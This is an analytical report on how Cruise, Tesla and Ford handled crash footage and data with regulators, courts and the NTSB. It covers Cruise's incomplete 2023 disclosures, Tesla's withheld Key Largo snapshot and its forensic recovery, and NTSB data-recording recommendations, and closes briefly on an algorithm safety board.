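The afternoon meeting with city officials, where the connection worked, came closest to a fair test of Cruise's plan. After the first viewing, a fire department official asked whether the car had stopped and then moved again. Two of the four Cruise employees present were also watching the video for the first time, and one compared the second movement to a "jolt of lightning". The video could alert viewers to the second movement when it played properly, but Cruise had already briefed NHTSA and the DMV by then, and nobody went back to correct those briefings.

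The telephone call to the CPUC is also in dispute. Cruise's caller said he offered to show the video and the CPUC's analyst declined. The analyst swore that the caller made no such offer. Quinn Emanuel found internal messages supporting the caller's version, including one from before the dispute began. Both agree that the caller didn't mention the dragging.

### Two accounts of the DMV meeting

According to the California DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023), the footage ended when the car first stopped, Cruise did not disclose that the car had moved again, and the department learned of the later movement only from another government agency.

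Most of the Cruise employees who attended told Quinn Emanuel that Wood played the full video, though it froze or blacked out at times. Several believed that the department saw all of it at least once. Some suggested that shocked officials had looked away from the screen. One employee, like the department, didn't think Wood had played the full video.

The surviving records don't settle the matter. Cruise's security staff examined Wood's computer and confirmed that he had the 45-second video at the time, along with shorter ones, and that he shared his screen for more than 20 minutes, but they couldn't establish which video he played. The meeting's agenda linked to a 12-second clip that ended before Cruise's car hit the woman. But Wood apologised to a colleague for "bandwidth issues" just after the meeting, well before anyone had a reason to invent them. At a later meeting, a DMV official reportedly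 asked for the nine-camera view that the department had seen before, but the 12-second clip also had nine views, so the request proves little.

The DMV's description of the footage doesn't fit the 12-second clip, which ended too soon to show the car stopping. It could fit the 14-second clip, or the full video if it cut out where it had failed for NHTSA an hour earlier. Quinn Emanuel thought the evidence favoured the full video, with a "significant likelihood" that a bad connection hid the dragging. The firm interviewed no regulators, so it was mostly weighing Cruise's evidence. The firm seems right, though, that the argument is beside the point, because Cruise never told the DMV that the car had dragged anyone.

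Cruise's behaviour over the next ten days made its account harder to believe. On 10 October the DMV asked in writing for footage from nine cameras, starting 60 seconds before the impact. Cruise didn't send it that night. On 13 October it showed the department a nine-minute video from six cameras, without the lower front views that showed the impact and the second movement most clearly. Officials objected, and Cruise uploaded the 45-second video that day. NHTSA had received the same file on the afternoon after the crash.

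### The written reports

NHTSA's crash reporting order requires companies to report certain crashes of automated cars within a day and update the report on the tenth day. According to NHTSA's *Consent Order* with Cruise, the form asks for "a written description of the pre-crash, crash, and post-crash details".

Cruise filed its one-day report at 2:37 p.m. on 3 October, 57 minutes after sending NHTSA the full video. The report left out the dragging. The paralegal who drafted it said he didn't know about the dragging. He sent the draft for approval to colleagues, including two company lawyers who knew that the car had moved again. One was the deputy general counsel who had called this the "biggest issue", and the other had written to a colleague about the video cutting out. The draft described the Nissan as "launching" the woman in front of the Cruise car, which the final version changed to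 "deflecting". Quinn Emanuel found no discussion of whether to add the dragging.

For the ten-day report, the paralegal asked colleagues whether there were any updates, particularly on the woman's condition. One replied "Unfortunately no", meaning only that he had no news about her condition. The paralegal thought he meant there were no updates of any kind, and filed a report saying so. No lawyer reviewed the report. Quinn Emanuel dates it to 10 October and NHTSA to 11 October.

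Some staff told Quinn Emanuel they thought the form called only for a description of the collision itself. The words "post-crash details" make that hard to accept. Cruise finally reported the second movement on 3 November, after GM urged it to.

Cruise also gave the CPUC an incomplete written account. The CPUC requested information on 5 October, and Cruise answered on the due date, 19 October, enclosing the full video. In its written answer, Cruise said that the car had pulled out of its lane before stopping but did not mention that the woman was underneath it.

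### An investigation that Cruise paid for

Cruise hired Quinn Emanuel on 25 October, the day after the DMV suspended its permits. The firm interviewed 88 current and former employees and contractors and reviewed more than 205,000 documents, including private messages between executives. An outsider would have needed a lawsuit or the power to demand records to get similar evidence.

Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership, mistakes of judgment and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, but found that the evidence did not establish that anyone had set out to deceive regulators in the briefings. Its main argument was that Cruise gave NHTSA the full video, and played it for city officials, on the same day that it was supposedly hiding the dragging from the DMV. This is a good argument against a company-wide plan to conceal the dragging, but a weaker one against the possibility that particular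 people, having seen the video fail to play properly, were content to let regulators miss what it showed. Employees recounted secondhand that a colleague at the DMV meeting had been relieved that the department didn't notice the dragging.

Quinn Emanuel couldn't recover all the evidence, even with full access. A contractor at the scene had taken more than 100 photos and videos, some showing a trail of blood along the car's path. Cruise's database recorded who had opened the incident's page, but not who had looked at the photos and videos. Witnesses were also harder to reach after Cruise laid off 24% of its staff in December. According to notes from an earlier internal review, two remote assistance operators had noticed the car's movement that night, and one said you could "see and hear the bumps". The firm learned of the operators only after the layoffs. One declined an interview and the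 other didn't reply.

The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith, in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)*, points out that the firm's clients included both Cruise and GM. The firm's report quotes Cruise's internal discussions at length but contains nothing about GM's, and almost nothing about the two companies' communications with each other. That is a serious gap, since pressure from GM led Cruise to disclose the dragging in its third NHTSA report. Readers can't tell when GM learned of the dragging or who at GM insisted on the correction.

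Smith also criticises the blacked-out passages in Exponent's analysis, which hide even the number of cameras on the car. Exponent relied on data from Cruise and said it couldn't guarantee that the data were complete. Smith is most critical of Cruise's dealings with the press. He thinks the company at some point began misleading the public intentionally, and the messages from the morning of 3 October support that view.

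Still, the report was damaging enough that it's hard to call it a whitewash. Cruise accepted its conclusions and announced that nine people, including leaders of its legal and government affairs teams, had left because of the company's response to the crash. Publication was only partly voluntary, because a CPUC judge had already ordered Cruise to file the report by 30 January 2024. The company released it five days before that deadline.

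The CPUC then used the report instead of ordering the independent investigation that San Francisco's transport agency wanted, according to SFist's *Cruise Fined $112,500 by CPUC Over Pedestrian-Dragging Incident But Avoids Independent Investigation* (2024). Federal prosecutors, who had their own investigators, counted the internal investigation in Cruise's favour. In *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California credits the company with publishing the findings, handing over some legally privileged documents and supplying information the government couldn't otherwise have obtained.

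### Which rules Cruise broke

Withholding a record, showing it without explanation and filing an incomplete report fell under different rules, and the penalties differed accordingly.

| Conduct | Rule that the authority invoked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping the full video from reporters | None | No penalty |
| Leaving the CPUC without a full account for 15 days | CPUC Rule 1.1, against misleading the commission | $112,500 (June 2024) |
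| Briefing the DMV without mentioning the second movement | State rules on misrepresenting safety information and on omissions that endanger the public | Suspension of both driverless permits (October 2023) |
| Omitting the dragging from two written reports | NHTSA's crash reporting order | $1.5 million (September 2024) |
| Submitting a false report to NHTSA | Federal criminal law on false records | $500,000 and a three-year deferred prosecution agreement (November 2024) |

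The DMV suspended the permits partly because of the briefing and partly because it judged the cars themselves unsafe. It based its finding of misrepresentation on Cruise's failure to disclose the second movement. If Wood did play the whole video, Cruise could have argued that this was disclosure, but the argument would have been weak because Cruise's staff knew that the connection had faltered and that nobody had asked about the dragging.

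The CPUC's Rule 1.1 is stricter. The agency's *Joint Assigned Commissioner's and Assigned Administrative Law Judge's Ruling* (2023) explains that a company can break the rule by leaving out essential facts, even without intending to mislead anyone. The ruling also accused Cruise of misleading the public in a 24 October blog post, which claimed that the company had "proactively shared information" with regulators. Cruise first offered $75,000 to settle. Claims Journal (2024) reported that it ended up paying the maximum of $7,500 for each of the 15 days.

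NHTSA's penalty was more than 13 times as large, even though NHTSA was the first regulator to get the full video and already had it when the one-day report arrived. Giving the agency the video didn't excuse Cruise from describing in writing what it showed. As part of the settlement, Cruise reviewed its earlier crash reports and added missing details to four of them, all about low-speed crashes without severe injuries.

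The criminal case concerned the same omission. Cruise admitted to providing a false record "with the intent to impede, obstruct, or influence" NHTSA's investigation. Ten months earlier, Quinn Emanuel had found that the evidence didn't establish an intent to mislead regulators. The admission only partly conflicts with that finding, because an intent to influence an investigation is broader than an intent to deceive, and the firm based its defence of Cruise mostly on the briefings and the video. But someone who had read only the company's investigation would not have expected Cruise to admit to this charge. Under the agreement, prosecutors can revive the case if Cruise breaks its terms within three years.

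The three financial penalties total about $2.1 million, compared with the $8 million that SFist reports Cruise paid the injured woman. Losing the permits probably cost the company more. Cruise recalled the software in 950 cars in November 2023, saying the corrected version would have kept the car still after the collision. According to NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025), Cruise had ceased business operations by the time the agency closed its defect investigation.

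## Tesla and the crash data recovered from a wrecked car, Key Largo 2019

A little after 9 p.m. on 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving home to Key Largo, Florida, in a Tesla Model S with Autopilot engaged. Autopilot controls steering and speed, but the driver has to keep watching the road. McGee dropped his phone and reached down for it. His car ran a stop sign at about 62 mph where the road ended in a T-junction, then hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe and pushed it into two people standing beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, died. Her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, suffered severe injuries.

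Tesla said for years that it didn't have the most important record of the Key Largo crash, until the victims' side recovered a copy from the wrecked car. In Cruise's San Francisco crash, nobody doubted that the company had the recordings. The most reliable account of the Tesla dispute is the *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (2025), in which Judge Beth Bloom of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida decided whether to penalise Tesla for failing to hand over the data.

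### How Tesla came to hold the only usable copy

After a crash, a car normally sends Tesla data that includes a "snapshot", a single file in which the Autopilot computer packs video and other data. Tesla's system unpacks the snapshot, stores the contents across its servers and indexes them under two identifiers, one for the car's Autopilot computer and one for the trip. Tesla can then produce an "augmented video", which overlays the camera footage with what the software had detected and its planned steering path.

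McGee's car sent its snapshot to Tesla almost immediately. The crash happened at 9:14 p.m. Florida time, according to Thadani and Siddiqui's Washington Post investigation, *Tesla said it didn't have key data in a fatal crash*. The file reached Tesla's servers at 9:16, according to Electrek's *Tesla withheld data, lied, and misdirected police and plaintiffs to avoid blame*, an account hostile to Tesla that quotes the trial transcripts at length.

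Tesla's system confirmed receipt, and the car then "unlinked" its own copy, as Teslas routinely did. Unlinking removes the entry a computer uses to find a file, but the contents stay on the chip until something overwrites them. So within minutes of the crash, Tesla had the only copy that could be opened normally.

### The police ask for help

Corporal David Riso of the Florida Highway Patrol led the homicide investigation. He took two computers from the car: the media control unit, which runs the touchscreen, and the Autopilot control unit, which contained the unlinked snapshot. The NTSB had told him that cars with Autopilot automatically send crash data to Tesla, according to *Paint It Black*, Kushner's (2026) reconstruction of the case for Business Insider.

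On 23 May 2019 Riso called Ryan McCarthy, Tesla's deputy general counsel. Riso later testified that he asked whether he needed a subpoena. McCarthy said he didn't, told him to write a letter instead, and told him what to put in it. Riso wrote the letter as instructed, which meant giving up the legal force of a subpoena and letting Tesla decide what the request covered. Tesla sent him the owner's manual, a video from the forward-facing camera, and call records and other data from the touchscreen system, but not the snapshot.

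McCarthy also arranged for Riso to take the two computers to a Tesla service centre on 19 June. A technician there, Michael Calafell, connected them to another Tesla, and Riso testified that Calafell told him the data was corrupted. Calafell usually dealt with damaged batteries. He had no training in forensic data recovery and had never downloaded Autopilot data.

Calafell later swore that he had never powered up the Autopilot unit. Tesla withdrew that account after finding evidence that contradicted it, and at trial Calafell said he hadn't read his sworn statement carefully enough. Powering up the unit could have destroyed the unlinked snapshot. Alan Moore, a forensic engineer who testified for the victims' side, said that doing so starts automatic processes, which can include software updates.

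Riso closed the case more than a year after the crash. In his final report he credited McCarthy with having provided "important evidence".

### How outsiders recovered the snapshot

Benavides Leon's sister sued Tesla on behalf of the estate in April 2021, and Angulo sued in August 2022. The court combined the two cases. Starting in May 2023, the plaintiffs asked for the crash data and the augmented video. Tesla produced the forward-facing video and some log data, but said it had no snapshot and so couldn't make the augmented video. At a hearing in May 2024, Tesla told the court it had already produced all the log data it had.

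In August 2024 the plaintiffs obtained both computers from the highway patrol, which had kept them as evidence for five years. Tesla suggested switching on the Autopilot unit to see what was on it. The plaintiffs' consultant, a hacker known online as greentheonly, had spent years taking Autopilot computers apart. He strongly objected because he thought this was exactly what someone would propose if they wanted to destroy the evidence.

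After a long argument over terms, both sides met on 30 October 2024 to inspect the units. Greentheonly extracted the data directly from the memory chips instead of using Tesla's software. Jason Lewis, a former Secret Service cybersecurity specialist, checked that he followed forensic procedure and made copies for each party. Greentheonly opened one of the copies in a Starbucks near Miami airport. Within minutes he found data marked for deletion, along with a record that Tesla had received the snapshot. He used the data to make his own augmented video over the next few days.

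Accounts differ on who recovered the data. Thadani and Siddiqui, who first reported greentheonly's part in the case, write that he did not testify. Electrek credits the recovery to Moore and other forensic engineers and doesn't mention greentheonly. Judge Bloom refers only to the plaintiffs' experts. Most likely, greentheonly extracted the data and Moore explained the results to the jury.

Faced with this evidence, Tesla admitted that it had had the snapshot since the litigation began. Electrek dates the admission to May 2025, but Judge Bloom had already described it in her order of 14 April.

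### Tesla's explanation

Tesla told the court that it had searched its servers for both of the snapshot's identifiers, found neither, and reasonably concluded that the car had never sent the file. It called its failure to find the file an honest mistake or, at worst, negligence. Its trial lawyer, Joel Smith, told the Washington Post that the company had been "clumsy". He also told the jury that Tesla would never have hidden the data, because it showed that McGee had time to react.

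The forward-facing video casts doubt on this explanation. David Shoemaker, who managed Tesla's Autopilot team, testified that Tesla would have received either all of the data or none of it. If that's right, Tesla should have known from having the video that the rest had arrived too. Shoemaker thought the most plausible explanation for the missing data was that someone at Tesla had deleted the snapshot, probably as part of a large batch of files.

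His explanation is hard to reconcile with Tesla's admission that the data was on its servers all along. Perhaps someone deleted the index entries or one of several copies, but the underlying files survived. That would also explain why the search failed, but Judge Bloom's order doesn't settle whether this happened. The plaintiffs alleged that someone had deliberately tried to delete the snapshot.

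The plaintiffs asked the judge either to enter judgment against Tesla without a trial or to treat the car as defective. Both are penalties for disobeying a discovery order, and they fall under a different part of Rule 37 from the one on lost electronic records. To get either, the plaintiffs had to show that Tesla acted wilfully or in bad faith, that this had damaged their case, and that a milder penalty wouldn't be enough.

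Judge Bloom was not persuaded that Tesla had "willfully withheld information or deliberately attempted to destroy evidence". She found the company had been negligent and ordered it to pay the plaintiffs' legal and expert costs for obtaining and testing the snapshot and the video. She also found that the delay had not damaged their case, because they now had all the data and the trial was three months away.

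By recovering the data, the plaintiffs removed much of the harm that could have justified a heavier penalty. If greentheonly had found nothing, the harm would have been far greater, but the plaintiffs might never have proved that Tesla had received the snapshot.

Negligence is a believable explanation for a bad database search, but less so for the whole sequence, which also includes the lawyer's instructions to the police and a false sworn statement. Still, Judge Bloom had reviewed the depositions, and outsiders have little basis for saying she was wrong about Tesla's intent.

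### What the car had detected

By the time of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), the two sides agreed on much of what the car had done. While McGee was reaching for his phone, the car detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and the parked Tahoe. It gave no audible warning and did not apply its emergency brakes. Autopilot shut itself off 1.65 seconds before impact and displayed a visual alert, but did not record why it had shut off.

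At 62 mph, a car covers about 91 feet per second. The table converts the reported distances into time, assuming constant speed.

| Event | Distance from impact | Time left |
|---|---|---|
| McGee could have seen the junction, had he looked | At least 1,000 feet | At least 11 seconds |
| Radar detected the Tahoe, according to the plaintiffs | Over 350 feet | Over 3.8 seconds |
| The augmented video shows the car detecting a vehicle | About 170 feet | 1.9 seconds |
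| Autopilot shut itself off | About 150 feet | 1.65 seconds |
| The video shows the car detecting a pedestrian | About 116 feet | 1.3 seconds |

A car traveling at 62 mph needs about 160 feet to stop when braking hard on a dry road, at about 0.8 times the force of gravity. A driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react covers another 136 feet first, for a total of about 296 feet. A warning at 350 feet could therefore have given McGee just enough room to stop. At 170 feet, a warning would have come too late, and only immediate automatic braking could have stopped the car, barely in time. So the radar claim, if correct, helps the plaintiffs much more than the detections in the video do.

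The data also bears on whether Autopilot should have been available on that road. Tesla's manual told drivers to use its steering feature only on highways and limited-access roads, and Card Sound Road is an unlit two-lane road that ends at a junction. According to Electrek, Moore testified that map data from the Autopilot computer marked the area as restricted for automatic steering, yet the system stayed on. That suggests Tesla already had the information it needed to disable Autopilot there.

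A record that the car detected an object doesn't establish that it should have braked. McGee had his foot on the accelerator, and the parties disagreed about whether this disabled automatic emergency braking. Moore never firmly concluded that the brakes should have activated. A Tesla representative testified that the 2019 braking system wasn't designed to respond to this kind of collision at a T-junction. If so, the failure to brake was a design limit rather than a malfunction, and the jury still had to decide whether the design was acceptable.

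Logs also could not show what McGee would have done in a differently designed car. The plaintiffs' experts conceded that his phone might have distracted him even without Autopilot.

### The case against the driver

Tesla blamed the crash entirely on McGee, and it had considerable evidence of his fault. He told the emergency operator, "Oh my God, I wasn't looking". He later testified that he knew before the crash that it was his job to respond to stop signs. He had also pressed the accelerator, overriding the 45 mph limit that Autopilot set on this kind of road. About 66 seconds before the impact, the car had displayed an alert that its cruise control would not brake while he pressed the accelerator. In its post-trial motion, Tesla (2025) argued that no car at the time could have prevented the crash.

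The plaintiffs didn't need to show that McGee was blameless. They argued that Autopilot was defective mainly because Tesla let drivers use it on roads it wasn't designed for and did too little to make sure they were paying attention, according to Marquette Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*. Autopilot locked out drivers who ignored repeated warnings, but they could reset it by putting the car in park and then back into drive. McGee had triggered 23 lockouts in three months of ownership, including one on the trip that ended in the crash. Tesla used this record as evidence that he was reckless, but it also supports the plaintiffs' case, because the company had recorded his repeated misuse without significantly restricting his access.

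On 1 August 2025 the jury assigned 67% of the fault to McGee and 33% to Tesla. It valued Angulo's losses at $70 million, according to Tesla's motion, and those of Benavides Leon's parents at $59 million, according to the law firm Hanson Bridgett. Tesla's 33% share came to about $42.6 million. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages, bringing Tesla's total to about $243 million. Before the trial, Tesla had turned down an offer to settle for $60 million, Kushner reports.

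In February 2026 Judge Bloom refused to overturn the verdict. Insurance Journal (2026) reports that she found the trial evidence "more than supports" the verdict and that Tesla had raised no new arguments. Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026) lists the case as pending there.

Several outside groups filed briefs supporting Tesla in July 2026. The Chamber's coalition objects to making manufacturers liable for leaving out features that are not standard in the industry. Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that Tesla did nothing reprehensible enough to deserve punishment. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that Florida's attorney general, joined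 by those of Alabama and Georgia, wants the court to throw out the judgment or at least limit punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages. That limit would be about $128 million if the court counted only Tesla's share of the compensatory damages, as Tesla wants.

### Did Tesla lose because of the missing data?

Only two claims against Tesla went to trial, defective design and failure to warn, according to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Parties' Motions in Limine*. Losing or withholding data after a crash isn't an element of either claim, so the jury did not hold Tesla liable for mishandling evidence.

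The jury heard about Tesla's handling of the crash data. According to Tesla's motion, three witnesses testified only about the data, and the plaintiffs presented the subject as a reason for punitive damages. Judge Bloom then ruled that it was irrelevant to punitive damages because the handling of the data hadn't caused the crash. But she refused to declare a mistrial or give the jury a corrective instruction. She also let the plaintiffs argue in closing that Tesla's behaviour showed "consciousness of guilt", meaning that the company acted as if it knew its product was defective. This account comes from Tesla, but it is specific about the rulings.

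The plaintiffs could therefore legally use the data dispute as indirect evidence of a defect, but not as a reason to punish Tesla. Jurors may not have kept these two uses separate. Missy Cummings, one of the plaintiffs' experts, told the press afterwards that she thought the jurors had understood the punitive damages as a response to a cover-up. She wasn't on the jury, however, and Tesla quoted her remark because it helped the company's argument for a new trial.

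Koopman and Nelson, the engineer and lawyer at the webinar on the case, pointed instead to Tesla's marketing, its weak monitoring of drivers and its failure to keep Autopilot off unsuitable roads. Insurance Journal reports that neither suggested the alleged deletion had inflamed the jury. Koopman cautioned that he hadn't yet read the transcripts.

The plaintiffs' case against the design was substantial enough to explain the jury's finding that Tesla was 33% at fault, even without a cover-up. The data dispute seems more likely to have influenced the $200 million in punitive damages, because jurors had spent three weeks hearing about Tesla's conduct, though nobody outside the jury room can measure that influence.

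Apart from its bearing on Tesla's honesty, the recovered data gave the jury a frame-by-frame picture of what the car had detected, and both sides relied on it. The plaintiffs said it showed that the system had detected the danger and given no warning, while Tesla said it showed how long McGee had been looking away.

### What it takes to extract the data independently

The plaintiffs needed the original hardware, and they had it only because the police had investigated a death and kept the parts. After a less serious crash, the computer would probably have gone to salvage with the rest of the car. The victims didn't own the car, so they had no right to collect its computer and had to subpoena the highway patrol.

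The plaintiffs also needed a forensic copy, made before anyone else switched the unit on. An ordinary copy contains only the files the computer still lists, so it would have missed the unlinked snapshot. The experts made a bit-for-bit image of the memory chip, including the space the computer treated as empty. In that space, Moore found the snapshot's file name, its location on Tesla's servers and its hash. The plaintiffs could then ask Tesla for that file instead of asking whether it had anything relevant.

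The knowledge needed to read Tesla's proprietary format was probably the hardest thing to obtain. Even the joint inspection, in which Tesla took part, gave the company only additional log data, not the snapshot. Greentheonly had learned the format by experimenting on Autopilot computers, starting with one he bought from salvage because he suspected Tesla of violating a software licence. Tesla had also paid him for reporting security flaws. Accident investigators don't normally have that background, and victims have no obvious way to find someone who does.

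The plaintiffs' lawyers had to pay experts and ask the court to compel Tesla's cooperation without knowing whether the snapshot still existed. Tesla reimbursed them only after they had found it, more than five years after the crash. A lawyer with a smaller case might reasonably have accepted Tesla's word that there was nothing to find.

This kind of data may also be getting harder to extract. Greentheonly told Thadani and Siddiqui that Tesla has tightened its controls and that he couldn't recover the data if the same accident happened today. He and Lewis are still investigating other crashes, including one in Illinois in which a 2025 Tesla drove into a tractor-trailer and the driver died. It is not yet public whether they can read that car's data.

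In other cases, plaintiffs who suspect Tesla of deleting evidence may be wrong. After a Tesla on Autopilot hit a group of police officers near Houston in 2021, the officers' lawyers alleged in a court filing that the company had probably deleted Autopilot data. According to a correction to Kushner's article, the lawyers later told Business Insider that discovery had shown Tesla had not deleted the data.

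## Federal crash investigators and the manufacturer's data

The victims of the Key Largo crash got Tesla's data only after more than five years, through a lawsuit and with a hacker's help. The NTSB, which investigates some road crashes as well as air accidents, can demand such data from the start. But it often can't read the data without the manufacturer's help, so its rules are meant to secure that help without giving the manufacturer control of the findings.

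### How the NTSB works

The NTSB investigates every civil aviation accident in the United States but chooses which road crashes to investigate. It determines a "probable cause" and recommends ways to prevent similar accidents. Under the regulation posted on CustomsMobile, its investigations have "no adverse parties" and do not determine anyone's liability or blame. Federal law also bars the use of the board's reports in lawsuits for damages, though lawyers may use the factual records its investigators compile.

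The agency can inspect records related to an accident, subpoena witnesses and evidence, and ask a federal court to enforce a subpoena. It can't order a recall or write a safety rule for cars. Those powers belong to NHTSA, the road safety regulator.

The NTSB gets most of its technical help through the party system, in which it invites organisations involved in the accident, such as the manufacturer, to lend it qualified staff who work under its direction. They sign an NTSB form agreeing not to withhold anything relevant to the investigation. They also agree not to release investigative information themselves, because a company with both the data and a role in the investigation could otherwise convince the public of its account before anyone had checked it. Under the regulation on FindLaw, parties that break the rules can lose their party status, among other penalties.

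Victims cannot join an NTSB investigation as parties, although the manufacturer can. The NTSB excludes anyone who represents claimants or insurers, which keeps litigation out of the investigation.

### Mountain View, 2018

On 23 March 2018 Walter Huang, a 38-year-old Apple engineer, was driving a Tesla Model X on Autopilot near Mountain View, California. The car moved left into the paved wedge between the motorway and an exit ramp and hit the end of a concrete barrier at about 71 mph. Huang died in hospital.

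Tesla became a party to the investigation and almost immediately began publishing its own account. Fortune's *The Tesla Autopilot Crash Investigation* (2018) lists the statements by date. On 27 March Tesla said that it hadn't yet retrieved the car's logs, and blamed a damaged safety barrier for the severity of the crash. Three days later it had the logs and announced that Autopilot had been on, that Huang had received several warnings earlier in the drive, and that the car had not detected his hands on the wheel in the six seconds before the crash.

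The NTSB said it was unhappy. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, replied that the NTSB was only "an advisory body" and that Tesla would always release critical safety data at once. In a letter to Musk, NTSB chairman Robert Sumwalt recalled explaining the rules to him by telephone on 6 April and mentioning an earlier breach by Tesla (NTSB, 2018). Musk had said he wanted Tesla to remain a party. On about 10 April, Tesla argued in another statement that the crash could only have happened if Huang wasn't paying attention.

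The two sides disagree about whether Tesla withdrew from the investigation or was removed. Tesla said it withdrew because it could not accept an agreement that kept information from the public for more than a year. It also accused the NTSB of feeding incomplete information to the press. Sumwalt wrote that he had told Musk on 11 April that the NTSB was revoking Tesla's party status because Tesla's latest statement was incomplete and speculated about the cause of the crash.

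Tesla's concern about the delay was reasonable, since the final report took 23 months. But the party agreement didn't stop the company from protecting other drivers. Sumwalt said that companies remained free to act quickly against a threat to public safety, according to AutoConnectedCar (2018). In its 10 April statement, Tesla mostly argued about who was at fault.

The probable cause in the NTSB's *Collision Between a Sport Utility Vehicle Operating With Partial Driving Automation* shows how much Tesla had left out.

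| Tesla's public account | What the NTSB found |
|---|---|
| The damaged barrier made the crash worse | The damaged barrier did make Huang's injuries worse |
| Huang's hands were off the wheel, and he had ignored warnings | A phone game had probably distracted him, and he relied too much on Autopilot |
| The crash could only have happened if he wasn't paying attention | Autopilot steered the car into the wedge because of its own limitations, and Tesla's monitoring of drivers was ineffective |

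Tesla's facts were mostly right, but it presented them selectively. For example, it mentioned warnings "earlier in the drive" without saying that they came more than 15 minutes before the crash, according to the NTSB's preliminary report.

Both sides also knew that Huang had complained about Autopilot at that spot. Tesla cited this to argue that he should have known better. The Nation Thailand's *Deadly Tesla crash tied to technology and human failures, NTSB says* reports that the NTSB found Autopilot had steered toward the same area days earlier and Huang had corrected it. That history counts against Huang, but it also suggests a repeated fault in the system.

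The NTSB still had access to evidence after removing Tesla as a party to the investigation. It still expected Tesla to answer data requests, and its findings drew on data downloaded from the car. The punishment was also fairly mild, since Tesla remained a party to two other NTSB investigations.

### Katy, 2026

On the evening of 19 June 2026, a Tesla Model 3 in Katy, Texas, went straight through a junction where traffic has to turn right and crashed into a brick house, killing Martha Avila, 76, who was standing in the front room. The driver, Michael Butler, told the sheriff's office that an automated driving system had been engaged. Avila's family sued Butler and Tesla within a week and made the same claim, according to *Tesla sued over fatal Texas crash the driver says happened on Autopilot* (Stan, 2026).

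Tesla gave a different account. On 22 June its head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, posted that Butler had overridden the system by pressing the accelerator all the way down, reached 73 mph, and kept the pedal pressed even after the crash. The NTSB announced its investigation two days later, according to TTNews' *NTSB Opens Probe Into Fatal Tesla Crash in Texas* (2026). Tesla was therefore not yet a party to the investigation or bound by a party agreement when Elluswamy posted.

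Butler and Tesla each had an obvious reason to blame the other, and after Key Largo nobody could be expected to take Tesla's word for what its data showed. But on 15 July the NTSB's *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026) supported Tesla's account. Data recovered from the car indicated that Butler had engaged Full Self-Driving (Supervised), Tesla's more advanced driver-assistance system, and then overridden it by pressing the accelerator to 100%. The car crashed at more than 70 mph on a street with a 30 mph limit.

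Butler may therefore have been telling the truth when he said the system was on. But the finding is strong evidence that the software didn't command the acceleration. It is more credible coming from the NTSB than from Tesla because the NTSB has no stake in the answer and can demand the underlying records.

The confirmation may be less independent than it sounds, though. The NTSB doesn't say who decoded the data. The only parties to its investigation are Tesla and the Harris County Sheriff's Office, which probably has nobody who could challenge Tesla's engineers on how to read a Tesla log. Prosecutors had already charged Butler with manslaughter and also said in their documents that he had overridden the system, according to ABC7 Chicago's *Man charged with manslaughter after Tesla crashes into Texas home, killing woman* (2026). If Tesla, the prosecutors and the NTSB all relied on data from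 the same car, their agreement is weaker evidence than three independent findings would be. Security video confirms the car's path but can't show what made it accelerate.

The report doesn't explain why Butler pressed the accelerator or address the family's claim that the car should have detected the end of the road and stopped. In the Key Largo crash, McGee also had his foot on the accelerator, and the jury still assigned Tesla a third of the fault. The NTSB has not yet determined a probable cause for the Katy crash and expects that to take 12 to 24 months.

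### Nine years of asking for standard data

The main question in Katy was about the accelerator, which federal rules for event data recorders already cover. No federal rule requires a car to record what its driver-assistance system was doing. The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) shows the consequences in two 2024 crashes, in which Ford cars using BlueCruise, Ford's hands-free driving system, hit stationary vehicles and killed three people.

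In the San Antonio crash, the BlueCruise computer failed to record the collision, and the data sent to Ford stopped five and a half minutes before it. In the Philadelphia crash, the computer saved only the last two seconds, and the images were very blurry. Ford had to get a special tool from a supplier to retrieve the data. Without Ford's help, the NTSB and the police could not have determined whether BlueCruise was on.

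Ford doesn't appear to have hidden anything. It learned of the San Antonio crash from an online forum nearly two weeks later, and of the Philadelphia crash from the NTSB about a month later. The records were poor because Ford had decided for itself what to record and not designed its data collection for crash investigations.

The NTSB had been asking for a standard since its first investigation of a fatal Autopilot crash.

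| Year | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2017 | The NTSB asks regulators to define the data needed, make new cars record it, and require standard crash reports |
| 2020 | It repeats the request; NHTSA answers that it is doing research; the NTSB rates the response unacceptable |
| 2021 | NHTSA orders manufacturers to report certain crashes, which meets part of the request |
| 2024 | NHTSA lengthens the recording period for event data recorders but adds no data on automation; it plans a further proposal |
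| 2025 | NHTSA drops the planned proposal |
| 2026 | The NTSB closes its 2017 recommendations as "Unacceptable Action/Superseded" and issues new ones |

The reply from NHTSA (2020) lists committees, liaison work and studies, but gives no date for a requirement. The agency wrote that it was "evaluating" better data logging, and left a bracketed drafting note, "OR RESEARCHING", after that word. Technical difficulty is a poor excuse for the delay that followed, because the European Union has required new car models to record the state of their safety systems since July 2022.

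The NTSB (2026) newly recommends that NHTSA require cars to record at least whether the driver-assistance system was available and engaged, what alerts it gave, and any faults. It also wants cars to notify their manufacturers automatically after a serious crash. In the 2017 version, the NTSB said investigators should have ready access to the data, but it left this out of the new one. The omission may matter less than it seems, because the rule that the NTSB wants to amend already requires manufacturers to make a tool for reading the recorder commercially available. According to Shepardson, NHTSA said only that it would review the recommendations.

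### Would a similar body work for AI?

Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, proposed a "National Algorithms Safety Board", modelled on the NTSB, about a decade ago. The best argument for such a board is that it could compel developers to give investigators access. At present a developer can refuse to provide the logs and model access that Ezell and colleagues recommend. METR was able to investigate OpenAI's agents in 2026 because OpenAI invited it to.

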